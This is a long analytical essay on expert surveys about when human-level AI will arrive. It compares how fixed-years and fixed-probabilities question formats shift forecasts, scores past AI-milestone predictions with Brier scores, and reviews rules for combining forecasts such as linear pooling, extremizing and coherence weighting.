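The three dates divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later. Someone who spread probability equally across these periods would answer 25%, 50% and 75%. The fixed-probabilities group implied almost exactly these chances, so if the fixed-years group had spread its answers equally, the gap between the groups should have disappeared. Equal spreading fits the FAOL answers even worse, since the median fixed-years answers there never rose above 10%.

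People might also shift every probability towards 50%. *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs* (Grevenbrock, 2020) reports a similar pattern in surveys about survival, where people aged 50 to 70 underestimate their chances on average and people over 75 overestimate theirs. Such a shift would flatten the fixed-years curve, as AI Impacts observed. It could also explain the gap for retail salespeople, where the fixed-years median was 50%. But it would raise low probabilities, so it doesn't explain why the fixed-years group gave HLMI only 10% within ten years when the other group's answers implied 23%. Narrow ranges in the fixed-probabilities group don't explain this either, because they would make the two curves cross near the middle, whereas the fixed-years curve is lower throughout.

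People shown "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may anchor on those dates, taking them as sensible and adjusting too little from them. This should hardly matter for HLMI, because people who chose their own numbers typed 5, 20 and 50, which are close to the years offered. For FAOL they typed 40, 70 and 100, so seeing 10, 20 and 50 should have made the forecasts earlier, but the fixed-years answers were later.

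Evidence on this kind of anchoring is mixed. Payne and colleagues used first target ages of 55, 65 and 75 for different groups and found no effect. Rappange and colleagues compared people in their fifties, whose first target age was 60, with people in their sixties, whose first was 70. The two curves looked almost the same except that one began ten years later. This could be anchoring, but people who have reached their sixties also have good reason to expect to die at a later age.

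If people are reluctant to name far-off years, the fixed-probabilities group's dates will be too early, which matches the direction of the gap between the groups. But this reluctance should have little effect on close dates, and one group put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away while the other put it 10 years away. Surely nobody is reluctant to type "10". Respondents also gave distant dates for FAOL, with a median of 200 years for a 90% chance in 2016.

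The way a period is described can also affect how long it feels. Tetik, Faro and Zhang (2022), in *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, found that "another 34 years" seems shorter to people than "until the age of 84", even when both describe the same lifetime. This can't have caused the gap in ESPAI, which used numbers of years in both forms, but the finding does suggest that asking for a calendar year could produce a third set of dates.

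Rounding years explains the gap no better than rounding percentages does. About 70% of the ages people named in the Dutch study were multiples of five, but rounding 27 years to 25 or 30 moves a date by only two or three years.

Rounding can push answers in one direction, though. In Comerford and Robinson's experiment, 18 people said they were 100% certain to live to 65, but only three said they had a 0% chance of dying by then. Answers of 50% are also unreliable. In a 2006 survey of older Americans, 23% of those who answered gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75, but when asked again, only 37% of that group said they considered the two outcomes equally likely. Both habits could distort the fixed-years answers, but answering 50% would narrow the gap at 20 years.

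According to Payne and colleagues, asking about an event makes people think of reasons it might happen. A question about the chance of HLMI within 20 years should therefore bring to mind reasons why HLMI might arrive and make the dates earlier, which is again the wrong direction. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the group for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived by then. If AI researchers react as people do to questions about their own lives, this wording would make the fixed-years dates later still.

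A possibility that fits better is that the fixed-probabilities question encourages people to assume that HLMI will arrive, because they have to name a year by which the chance is 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI never arrives should write "never", and some people do. Others may set their doubts aside and say when it would arrive if it did.

If everyone in the fixed-probabilities group set aside any doubts about whether HLMI would ever arrive, and the typical researcher gave it a 60% chance of ever arriving, then the fixed-years answers should be 60% of the other group's. This gives 14%, 30% and 46%, close to the actual 10%, 30% and 50%. It would also explain why death is different, since nobody doubts that it will come.

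This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 60% comes from the answers for 20 years. Only the other two rows test it, and they use medians and straight lines. The explanation also fits the answers about retail salespeople poorly, since presumably few researchers believe that machines will never be able to do that job. It may explain part of the gap for HLMI and FAOL but little of the gap for ordinary jobs. A separate question, "Do you think this will ever happen?", would show how many people in each group had such doubts.

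### Asking the same people twice

None of these comparisons can decide whether AI researchers have settled beliefs, because ESPAI never asked one person both ways. AI Impacts could do that in four steps:

1. Give half of the researchers the fixed-years form and half the fixed-probabilities form.
2. A few weeks later, give most of them the other form, without showing their earlier answers. Choose the numbers so that the answers can be compared directly. If a researcher said that the chance reaches 50% in 2046, ask for the chance by 2046, among several other dates. A control group answers the first form again.
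3. Show each person any conflict: "You gave 50% by 2046, and later 30% by 2046." Ask which answer she wants to keep, and let her choose a number in between, a range, or no preference. Put the two answers on the screen in random order.
4. Several months later, ask everyone again, with the form chosen at random.

The control group matters because people change their answers even when the question stays the same. If a researcher moves from 50% to 30% on the same question, the question's form didn't cause the change. Only the extra disagreement among people who switched forms would count as a framing effect.

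If most people have a settled belief and one form distorts it, they should tend to keep their answer to the other form, regardless of which answer they gave first. Months later, their answers to both forms should agree with the one they kept. If people instead construct their answers when asked, they might keep whichever number they gave most recently, and the gap would return in the last step, once they had forgotten the conflict. Some people might say that both numbers seem fine, and they would be the best candidates for having imprecise credences.

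The few weeks between the first two steps are essential, because people who see both forms of the question together may make their answers consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in AI systems. Their forecasts of linked events were incoherent when researchers asked about one event at a time. When the researchers asked about all the events at once, the incoherence almost vanished, leaving about as much as rounding would cause.

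Even with a delay, the first question may change what people think later. Payne and colleagues found that people who estimated their life expectancy before being asked about annuities, which pay an income for life, said they were more likely to buy one than people who answered in the other order. AI Impacts could measure such an effect by adding new researchers in the last step and comparing their answers with those of researchers who had taken part from the start.

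The test would need far fewer participants than the 2,778 in the 2023 survey. If 70 out of 100 people gave later dates under the fixed-years form and 30 gave earlier ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, because 100 tosses of a fair coin give 70 or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries. The individual answers would also show whether most researchers shift a little or a minority shift a lot.

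If the pattern in the Dutch survey holds here, many researchers' two answers will differ by far more than the average gap, and some will differ in the opposite direction. Adding a fixed number of years to every researcher's date would then correct the group's average but move many individual forecasts further from the answers those researchers give when asked the other way.

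## Which form of question has come closer to the truth?

Even if researchers construct their answers on the spot, one form of the question may still produce better forecasts. AI Impacts does not know which form is more reliable. Forecasts of HLMI can't yet be used to compare them, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and AI has since managed some of them. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* dates the final questionnaire 17 May 2016, so forecasts for "within ten years" fell due in mid-2026.

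AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for each task in both forms. Each researcher saw four tasks, so there are only about 22 answers per task in each form. If we join the fixed-probabilities group's medians with straight lines, that group gave the higher chance of success within ten years on 21 tasks, the fixed-years group did on four, and the two groups agreed on five. The medians don't show which group was higher on the other two.

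### Scoring dates and probabilities

Fixed-years answers are easy to score. The analyst works out the Brier score of each one and averages the scores over people and tasks.

Fixed-probabilities answers are dates, so the natural check is to count how many of the events have happened by those dates. If the answers are well calibrated, about 10% of the events will have happened by the year given for 10%, half by the year given for 50%, and 90% by the year given for 90%. If only a fifth have happened by their 50% years, the dates were too early.

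These two checks don't give comparable numbers, so to compare the two forms of question, an analyst has to convert both kinds of answer into probabilities for the same date. This is simple for the 2016 medians, because on 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the fixed-probabilities group's three median answers was exactly ten years. On 15 of those 24, ten years was the median answer for a 50% probability.

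If tasks of some kind have a true probability f of becoming feasible in time, a forecast of p scores worse than a forecast of f by (p − f)² on average. The form of question that produces forecasts closer to f should therefore score better. If one group says 30% and the other says 50%, the group that said 50% does better on average when f is above 40%, so faster progress favors that group.

### Poker and history essays

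Two tasks show how this works.

| | Win the World Series of Poker | Write a good high-school history essay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years group: chance within 10 years | 70% | 25% |
| Fixed-probabilities group: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | 1, 3 and 5.5 | 2, 7 and 15 |
| Year achieved | 2019 | 2023 |
| Brier score at 10 years, fixed-years | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Brier score at 10 years, fixed-probabilities | 0.01 or less | 0.12 |

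The years of achievement come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series champion, and all three judges who assessed the milestones counted this as a success. The essay-writing milestone is more debatable. The survey required the essay to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander dates this to 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Levermore (2023) judged in February of that year that AI had not yet done it.

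In both cases the 50% year turned out almost exactly right, and the fixed-probabilities group has the better score. But both tasks are ones that AI has achieved, and on those the group with the higher probability always scores better. An analyst who looked only at achieved milestones would nearly always conclude that the earlier form was more accurate, however many of its other dates had passed without result. (Transcribing speech is an exception that follows the same rule. There the fixed-years group gave the higher chance, 65% against 50%, and AI did it by 2022.)

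### Tasks that AI has not yet done

A fair comparison has to include every task at the same date. It also has to account for the survey's definition of "feasible", which is that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. A lab that first folds laundry well in early 2027 could probably have done so within a year of mid-2026, so the forecast for 2026 would count as correct. Levermore allowed for this by adding a year to each deadline. By the same rule, final scoring of the ten-year answers should wait until mid-2027.

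Some tasks may also be feasible but untried. After poker, the next task the 2016 researchers expected AI to manage was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. AI had not done it when Alexander wrote, but no big lab has an obvious reason to spend a year on it. Counting every untried task as a failure would unfairly favor the form of question that produces later dates.

One way round this is to work out the scores for different assumptions. Of the 24 tasks with a fixed-probabilities answer for exactly ten years, Levermore and Alexander agree that AI had done eight by early 2023. That leaves 16 in doubt. These are the average Brier scores of the two sets of medians:

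| Tasks feasible by mid-2026, besides the eight | Fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Phone banking, StarCraft, Atari with little practice, and laundry | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| All 16 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Which group came closer to the truth depends on which tasks are assumed to have been feasible in time, and four tasks are enough to change the answer. The fixed-probabilities group gave each of these four a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, while the fixed-years group gave them between 40% and 70%. If only two of the four were feasible in time, and none of the other 12, the fixed-years group would still be closer.

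These scores are rough because they come from medians, which hide individual errors. AI Impacts has everyone's answers, so it could measure accuracy much better by scoring each answer in both forms. It would first need judges who had not seen the forecasts to decide which tasks were feasible by 2026.

### What the published scorings show

Nobody has published a comparison of how accurate the two forms have been. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because in 2023 none of the fixed-years dates had arrived. By then, 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, and the median answers got a Brier score of 0.21. Eight tasks had passed their 50% year, and AI had done four of them, as good calibration would predict. Moving all the dates 1.5 times further away worsened the score to about 0.27, and moving them 1.5 times closer worsened it to 0.29.

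The score of 0.21 is respectable but less impressive than it sounds, because giving every task the same 31% chance would have scored the same, though one could only know to choose 31% in hindsight. Levermore's method also rounded probabilities down. For example, he counted a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten as having a 10% chance within five and a half.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 answers, finding six of the 50% dates too early and six too late. But nine milestones came sooner than forecast, and none later, when judged against the answers a new group of researchers gave AI Impacts about the same tasks in 2022.

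That second result partly reflects when Alexander checked. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest of the 2022 panel's 50% dates was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. The 10% dates provide stronger evidence. Eight of the nine milestones came before the researchers had given them a 10% chance, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such cases among 32 tasks. Some of the eight were not really forecasts, though. For example, AI had already beaten champions at poker when the researchers predicted that it would do so in 2027.

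Alexander suspects that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. The 2016 medians fit this pattern. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance, and either 15 or 20 years for a 90% chance. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date for a 50% chance moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if people had kept naming the same number of years. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later.

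If "about ten years" is a stock answer, the fixed-probabilities form did well in 2016 partly because AI happened to take about that long. In 2022, the same answer was far too long. A good score in one round is therefore weak evidence of how well the form will do in the next.

### Forecasts of recent progress

Forecasts outside ESPAI have recently tended to give dates that were too late. Hardly any of them compare the two forms of question, so we can't use them to judge which form is better.

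Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but some of his forecasts were still badly off. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

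ESPAI's largest known miss was also in mathematics. In the 2024 round, the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd points out that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Experts had disagreed widely on a LEAP question about the same kind of problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

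Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. AI did win gold that year, so their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluator METR in hours of human expert work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast for December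 and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

The record for 2025 is more mixed. The research group Epoch AI examined the forecasts that 421 people, mostly recruited online, had made about that year. These are some of their medians:

| By the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
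| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in ESPAI did. They did fairly well in 2025, with benchmark forecasts that were about right or somewhat low, but even they expected only half the actual revenue.

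Forecasts can also be too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, included many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. They were grading the work of their own group, the AI Futures Project. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

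### Many hits from the same cause

The 32 milestones, and the dozen more that Todd and Epoch add, are not independent, so they are a weaker sample than they look. Alexander reports that ChatGPT alone met five of ESPAI's milestones three months after the 2022 survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. Counting them as five separate errors would exaggerate the evidence, because they all came from one mistake, failing to foresee a good general language model.

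Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If every pair of milestones has the same correlation ρ, then n milestones carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 32 tasks provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Adding more tasks would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent tasks can never exceed one divided by the correlation, or about 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for ESPAI's milestones, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But Epoch notes that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because a single underlying ability drives them.

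The fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of sorting long lists within ten years and a 90% chance of answering factual questions, while the fixed-years group gave each 50%. AI did both by 2022. Each success is 1.8 times as likely if the first group's figure is right, so two independent successes would favor that group by 1.8 × 1.8, or about 3.2 to 1. If the same advance produced both, the ratio is only 1.8 to 1.

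Forecasters' errors also have shared causes. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and that assumption made several of his forecasts too slow.

### From single tasks to every task

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they master. In 2023, Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and games. A form of question that gave accurate dates for essay writing but not for laundry could have an excellent average score and still put HLMI much too early.

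Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting either. Levermore looked for evidence on this and found none for or against it. In Epoch's data, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance, so we can tell almost nothing from one year of outcomes about whose HLMI date was better.

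The fixed-probabilities question may also lead people to ignore their doubts about whether an event will ever happen. Ignoring those doubts does no harm when forecasting tasks that AI goes on to achieve, and may even improve the scores. It would matter much more for HLMI if there is a real chance that HLMI never arrives.

### Should we now prefer the earlier form?

The best argument for preferring the fixed-probabilities form is that it produces earlier dates, and forecasters' dates tend to be too late. In 2023 there was no reason to think either form better, so equal weights made sense. Since then, AI has progressed faster than most groups of forecasters expected, including the AI researchers in ESPAI itself. The form that produces later dates therefore probably adds to the error, whatever the reason the two forms differ.

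The median chance of HLMI by 2043 was 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and 30% in the other, so anyone who now puts the chance above 40% should expect the fixed-probabilities answer to score better, even without being certain that HLMI will arrive by then. Given what AI did in 2026, many people would put the chance above 40%.

But the 40% test also shows the argument's weakness. Someone who has decided from recent progress that the chance is above 40% already has a forecast, and the question form adds nothing to it. If that person makes the survey's date earlier because progress has been fast, and also drops the fixed-years answers for that reason, they count the same evidence twice. Fast progress shows that the forecast dates were too late, but not that asking for probabilities made them so. The 2022 panel's 50% dates for narrow tasks were also too late, even though people had named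 the years themselves.

The direct evidence about the forms is still the 2016 survey, and which form did better there depends on whether labs could have built machines to fold laundry and answer bank customers' calls by 2026. On balance, the record justifies giving more weight to the fixed-probabilities answers, but not discarding the others. Giving the fixed-probabilities group two thirds of the weight instead of half brings the 50% date for HLMI forward by only about three years, whereas news about AI moved the survey's forecast four times as far between 2022 and 2023.

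## Which aggregation rules have proved more accurate?

Even if we prefer one question form to the other, we still have hundreds of answers to combine. Researchers have tested many rules for combining forecasts on questions with known answers. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* cites a 1989 review that found almost unanimous evidence that combining forecasts makes them more accurate. Researchers disagree more about whether any rule reliably beats a plain average.

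### Correcting everyone's answers together

The five panels that Predd and colleagues studied show what correction adds to averaging. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which 24 were combinations such as "A and not B". Joint correction means finding the coherent forecast nearest to the whole panel's answers. These are the average Brier scores:

| Panel | People | Raw answers | Linear average | Joint correction |
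|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Joint correction beat the plain average on every panel, by 3% to 14%. The gain was largest for stocks, probably because those questions used 30 basic events instead of ten. Fewer people had answered each question, so the plain average combined few answers, while joint correction could also use answers to related questions.

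Combining people's forecasts helped less with distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. On the economic questions, the raw forecasts were 15.3 percentage points higher for events that happened. Correcting each person's own contradictions raised this gap to 17.2 points, and correcting everyone's answers together brought it back to 15.3. The pattern was the same but weaker on three other panels.

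In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting inconsistent forecasts improves accuracy on the one question of interest. They took 1,587 forecasting questions and had a language model write related questions for each, such as one about the opposite event. A second model with web search then answered every question separately. The researchers scored only the original questions, so the guarantee that correction improves the total score didn't apply.

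Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers improved it by 6.6%. Averaging also removed roughly half of the incoherence, although it doesn't enforce coherence.

### Giving coherent people more weight

An analyst can also give less weight to people whose forecasts are incoherent. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, 40% that it was Buzz Aldrin, and 80% that it was one of the two. The first two numbers should add up to the third. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 30% and 90%, at a distance d of 0.17 from the originals. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−βd), so a perfectly coherent person always gets 1, and a higher β penalizes incoherence more. The person in this example gets 0.84 with β = 1, 0.18 with β = 10, and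 practically zero with β = 100.

Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested weights of this kind on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. The weights made the forecasts significantly more accurate than correction alone did. But all the questions were about one election, so this is much closer to a single test than you might expect from the number of estimates.

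Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, corrected incoherent forecasts and gave more weight to the more coherent forecasters. This did up to 30% better than equal-weighted averaging. Some of their data came from 58 students who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers, correcting them all first to see what the weights added. The best weighting method cut the average error by a further 21.4%.

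### Does coherence make forecasts better?

The students' results suggest that coherence mostly worked as a sign of knowledge. About half of the students judged all four statements on a topic in a row, while the rest went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. Coherence weights helped much more in the second group, where it was harder to be coherent.

Collins and colleagues' explanation is that coherence is a better sign of knowledge when related questions are far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100% whatever the spacing, but one who is guessing will have forgotten the earlier guess and may contradict it. When the questions come together, anyone who can add can make guesses coherent. A student's coherence on the other 59 topics was also of little use, which would be odd if coherence were a general skill that improves judgement.

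In other tasks, people get the right answer by reasoning coherently. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people used statistics about two imaginary species of turtle to work out probabilities. The correct answers followed from Bayes' theorem, and giving more weight to coherent people cut the error by up to 38%. But four people answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Under the weights that penalised incoherence most, large groups could do worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of these four people.

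There is better evidence that coherence is a lasting trait of good forecasters. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, scores on it predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure collected. This is a reason to listen to people who reason carefully, but it doesn't show that making a careless person's forecasts coherent would make them as accurate.

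Researchers can change how coherent a language model's forecasts are and measure the effect on accuracy. *Dutch Books for Language Models* found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models, but more capable models may do better at both. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar correlation for some kinds of coherence and very little for others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions between related questions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

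Yuan and colleagues found that forecasts can become less accurate even when they are made perfectly coherent. When they asked an untrained language model to reconcile the conflicting answers, it removed all the contradictions but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Their own method, which used a model they had trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before changing it, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, about the same as for mechanical correction.

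Greater accuracy may improve coherence more than greater coherence improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more coherent. On balance, removing contradictions seems to improve accuracy a little by itself. It helps more when a contradiction leads someone to look at the evidence again, which is also the main argument for interviewing experts.

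### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Plain averaging can understate the combined evidence even if every forecaster is coherent and calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 80% if her clue favours the event and 20% if it doesn't. When both say 80%, their average is 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds from even to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

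The average still has a better expected Brier score (0.131) than one forecaster alone (0.160), but someone who saw both clues would score 0.118.

This happens whenever calibrated forecasters disagree. Let p and q be their forecasts, m the average of the two, and x the outcome, 1 or 0. E stands for the average over many questions.

- If the forecasters are calibrated, E[x] = E[p] = E[q], and also E[xp] = E[p²] and E[xq] = E[q²].
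- So E[xm] = ½E[p²] + ½E[q²].
- Subtracting E[m²] from both sides gives E[(x − m)m] = ¼E[(p − q)²].
- The right-hand side is positive unless p and q are always equal. Since x − m is zero on average, the outcome must tend to be above m when m is high and below m when m is low.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that no weighted average of different calibrated forecasts can be calibrated. Events with a high average forecast happen more often than the forecast implies, and events with a low one happen less often. They recommend transforming the average with the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. One such function, 3m² − 2m³, where m is the average, turns 80% into about 90% and leaves 50% unchanged.

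If the forecasters are overconfident, however, the average forecast's wider spread is useful. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Hora showing that a linear pool can then be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. The benefit depends on disagreement, because overconfident experts who give similar forecasts will have an overconfident average.

### Pushing the average outward

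Moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% is called extremizing. Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the mean, though not the median, towards 50%. Second, each forecaster stays closer to 50% because she knows she lacks information, even though the group together has more information than any member.

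Satopää and colleagues tested a simple version in 2014, on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They took the geometric mean of everyone's odds and raised it to a power a:

combined odds = (geometric mean of odds)^a

If a is above 1, the forecast moves closer to 0% or 100%. In the example with the two clues, a = 2 gives exactly the right answer. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* reports that this rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and more elaborate formulas, even though its statistical assumptions didn't fit the data. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) lists other successes but calls extremizing an ad hoc repair, because it corrects the bias of an average with no explanation of how large the correction should be.

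The best value of *a* depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both had seen the same clue, 80% would have been correct, and squaring the odds would have made the combined forecast overconfident. An analyst with many resolved questions can find the best *a* by trial and error, but nobody can do that for HLMI. AI researchers see many of the same papers, benchmarks and product launches, so their evidence overlaps a great deal and *a* should probably be close to 1.

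It isn't clear in which direction to extremize an average forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that each expert's forecast includes a shared starting assumption, so an average counts that assumption too heavily and extremizing removes the excess. The forecast should therefore move away from the starting assumption, which need not be 50%.

The average of the two median answers for HLMI by 2043 is 40%. Doubling its distance from the shared starting point on the log-odds scale lowers the forecast to 31% if that starting point was 50%, but raises it to 64% if it was 20%. Dates have the same problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) defines extremizing a quantity as moving it away from the average you would expect before seeing any forecasts, and for HLMI there is no agreed year to move away from.

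### Averaging years instead of probabilities

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in 2013 that averaging quantiles gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities, unless the forecasts are identical. For arrival curves, averaging quantiles means averaging the years at which the forecasters' curves reach each probability.

Suppose two experts both have bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 years, one centred on 2040 and the other on 2060. Averaging years gives a bell curve centred on 2050, still with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging probabilities also centres on 2050, but the distance between the two forecasts raises the standard deviation to about 14.

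Averaging the years experts give for each probability (their quantiles) should be more accurate than averaging their probabilities for each year if the experts differ mostly by chance and judge their own uncertainty roughly correctly. Lichtendahl and his coauthors tested both methods on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, even when the average of probabilities was already overconfident.

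Economists' forecasts of next year's inflation are usually close together, but AI researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are not. Suppose one researcher is sure that full automation of labor (FAOL) will arrive between 2035 and 2045, and another is sure it will arrive between 2135 and 2145. Averaging their years makes it certain to arrive between 2085 and 2095, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities, giving a 50% chance of arrival by 2045 that doesn't change until 2135. Averaging probabilities is surely the better way to summarize opinion that has two peaks.

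### Giving more weight to people with good scores

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their calibration and information on test questions. In 2017 Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on an index that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, such a result would occur about once in a thousand tries.

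However, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the questions held back. They scored better overall because they were about twice as informative, meaning much narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Clemen argued in 2008 that performance weights have no clear advantage on new questions. He left out one test question at a time and used the others to set the weights. Cooke replied that this is unfair to his model, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when the combined forecast is scored on that question. Colson and Cooke's larger test sets reduce this problem. Bolger and Rowe objected more generally in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because real expertise is so hard to measure.

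That objection seems weakest for short-range forecasting, where measuring forecasters' accuracy mainly takes effort. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise well-resourced tournament organizers to start with thousands of forecasters and score them on many questions. The objection is strongest for HLMI, since superforecasters, who had excellent records on geopolitics, still underestimated AI's progress.

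### How far the tests apply to AI dates

Nearly all of these tests used questions that resolved within months, or facts that somebody already knew. A rule that is slightly wrong on each of 69 questions can still be the most accurate on average. HLMI will arrive at most once, so an analyst has to base any parameter chosen for it on other evidence.

Some theorists have studied how to combine forecasts from experts without a track record. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) considers someone who has never dealt with the experts before and knows only the probabilities they state. It evaluates the combined forecast by how close it comes to that of an omniscient expert, who knows all the private evidence. But this theory assumes that the experts start from the same assumptions, reason correctly from what they see, and say what they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which studies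 similar problems, lists experts with biases, such as framing effects, as a question for future work.

Coherence weights are also much less useful for forecasting HLMI. They worked for the moon landing because some students knew the answer, whereas no AI researcher knows when HLMI will arrive. The weights might still favour careful respondents, but also anyone who answered 0% to every question.

Those extreme answers also make extremizing risky. Extremizing is justified if people give cautious forecasts because they know only part of the evidence, which is hard to believe of someone who answers 0% or 100%. Squaring the odds also makes the arbitrary cap on such answers matter more, since it turns a capped answer of 1% into about 0.01%.

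Equal-weighted linear pooling is therefore easier to defend for forecasts of AI arrival dates than for most of the questions in the tests. Its main fault is that it produces overly cautious forecasts, which does less harm when the experts rely on the same evidence and may well be overconfident.

### What the rules do with a framing effect

None of these rules can tell a difference caused by wording from a real disagreement. The median chance of HLMI by 2043 was 30% in the fixed-years group and 50% in the fixed-probabilities group. If we treat these as two forecasts with equal weight, the rules give:

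| Rule | Chance of HLMI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 40% |
| Correction by squared distance | 40% |
| Geometric pooling | 39.6% |
| Averaging years | about 35% |
| Geometric pooling, then squaring the odds | 30% |

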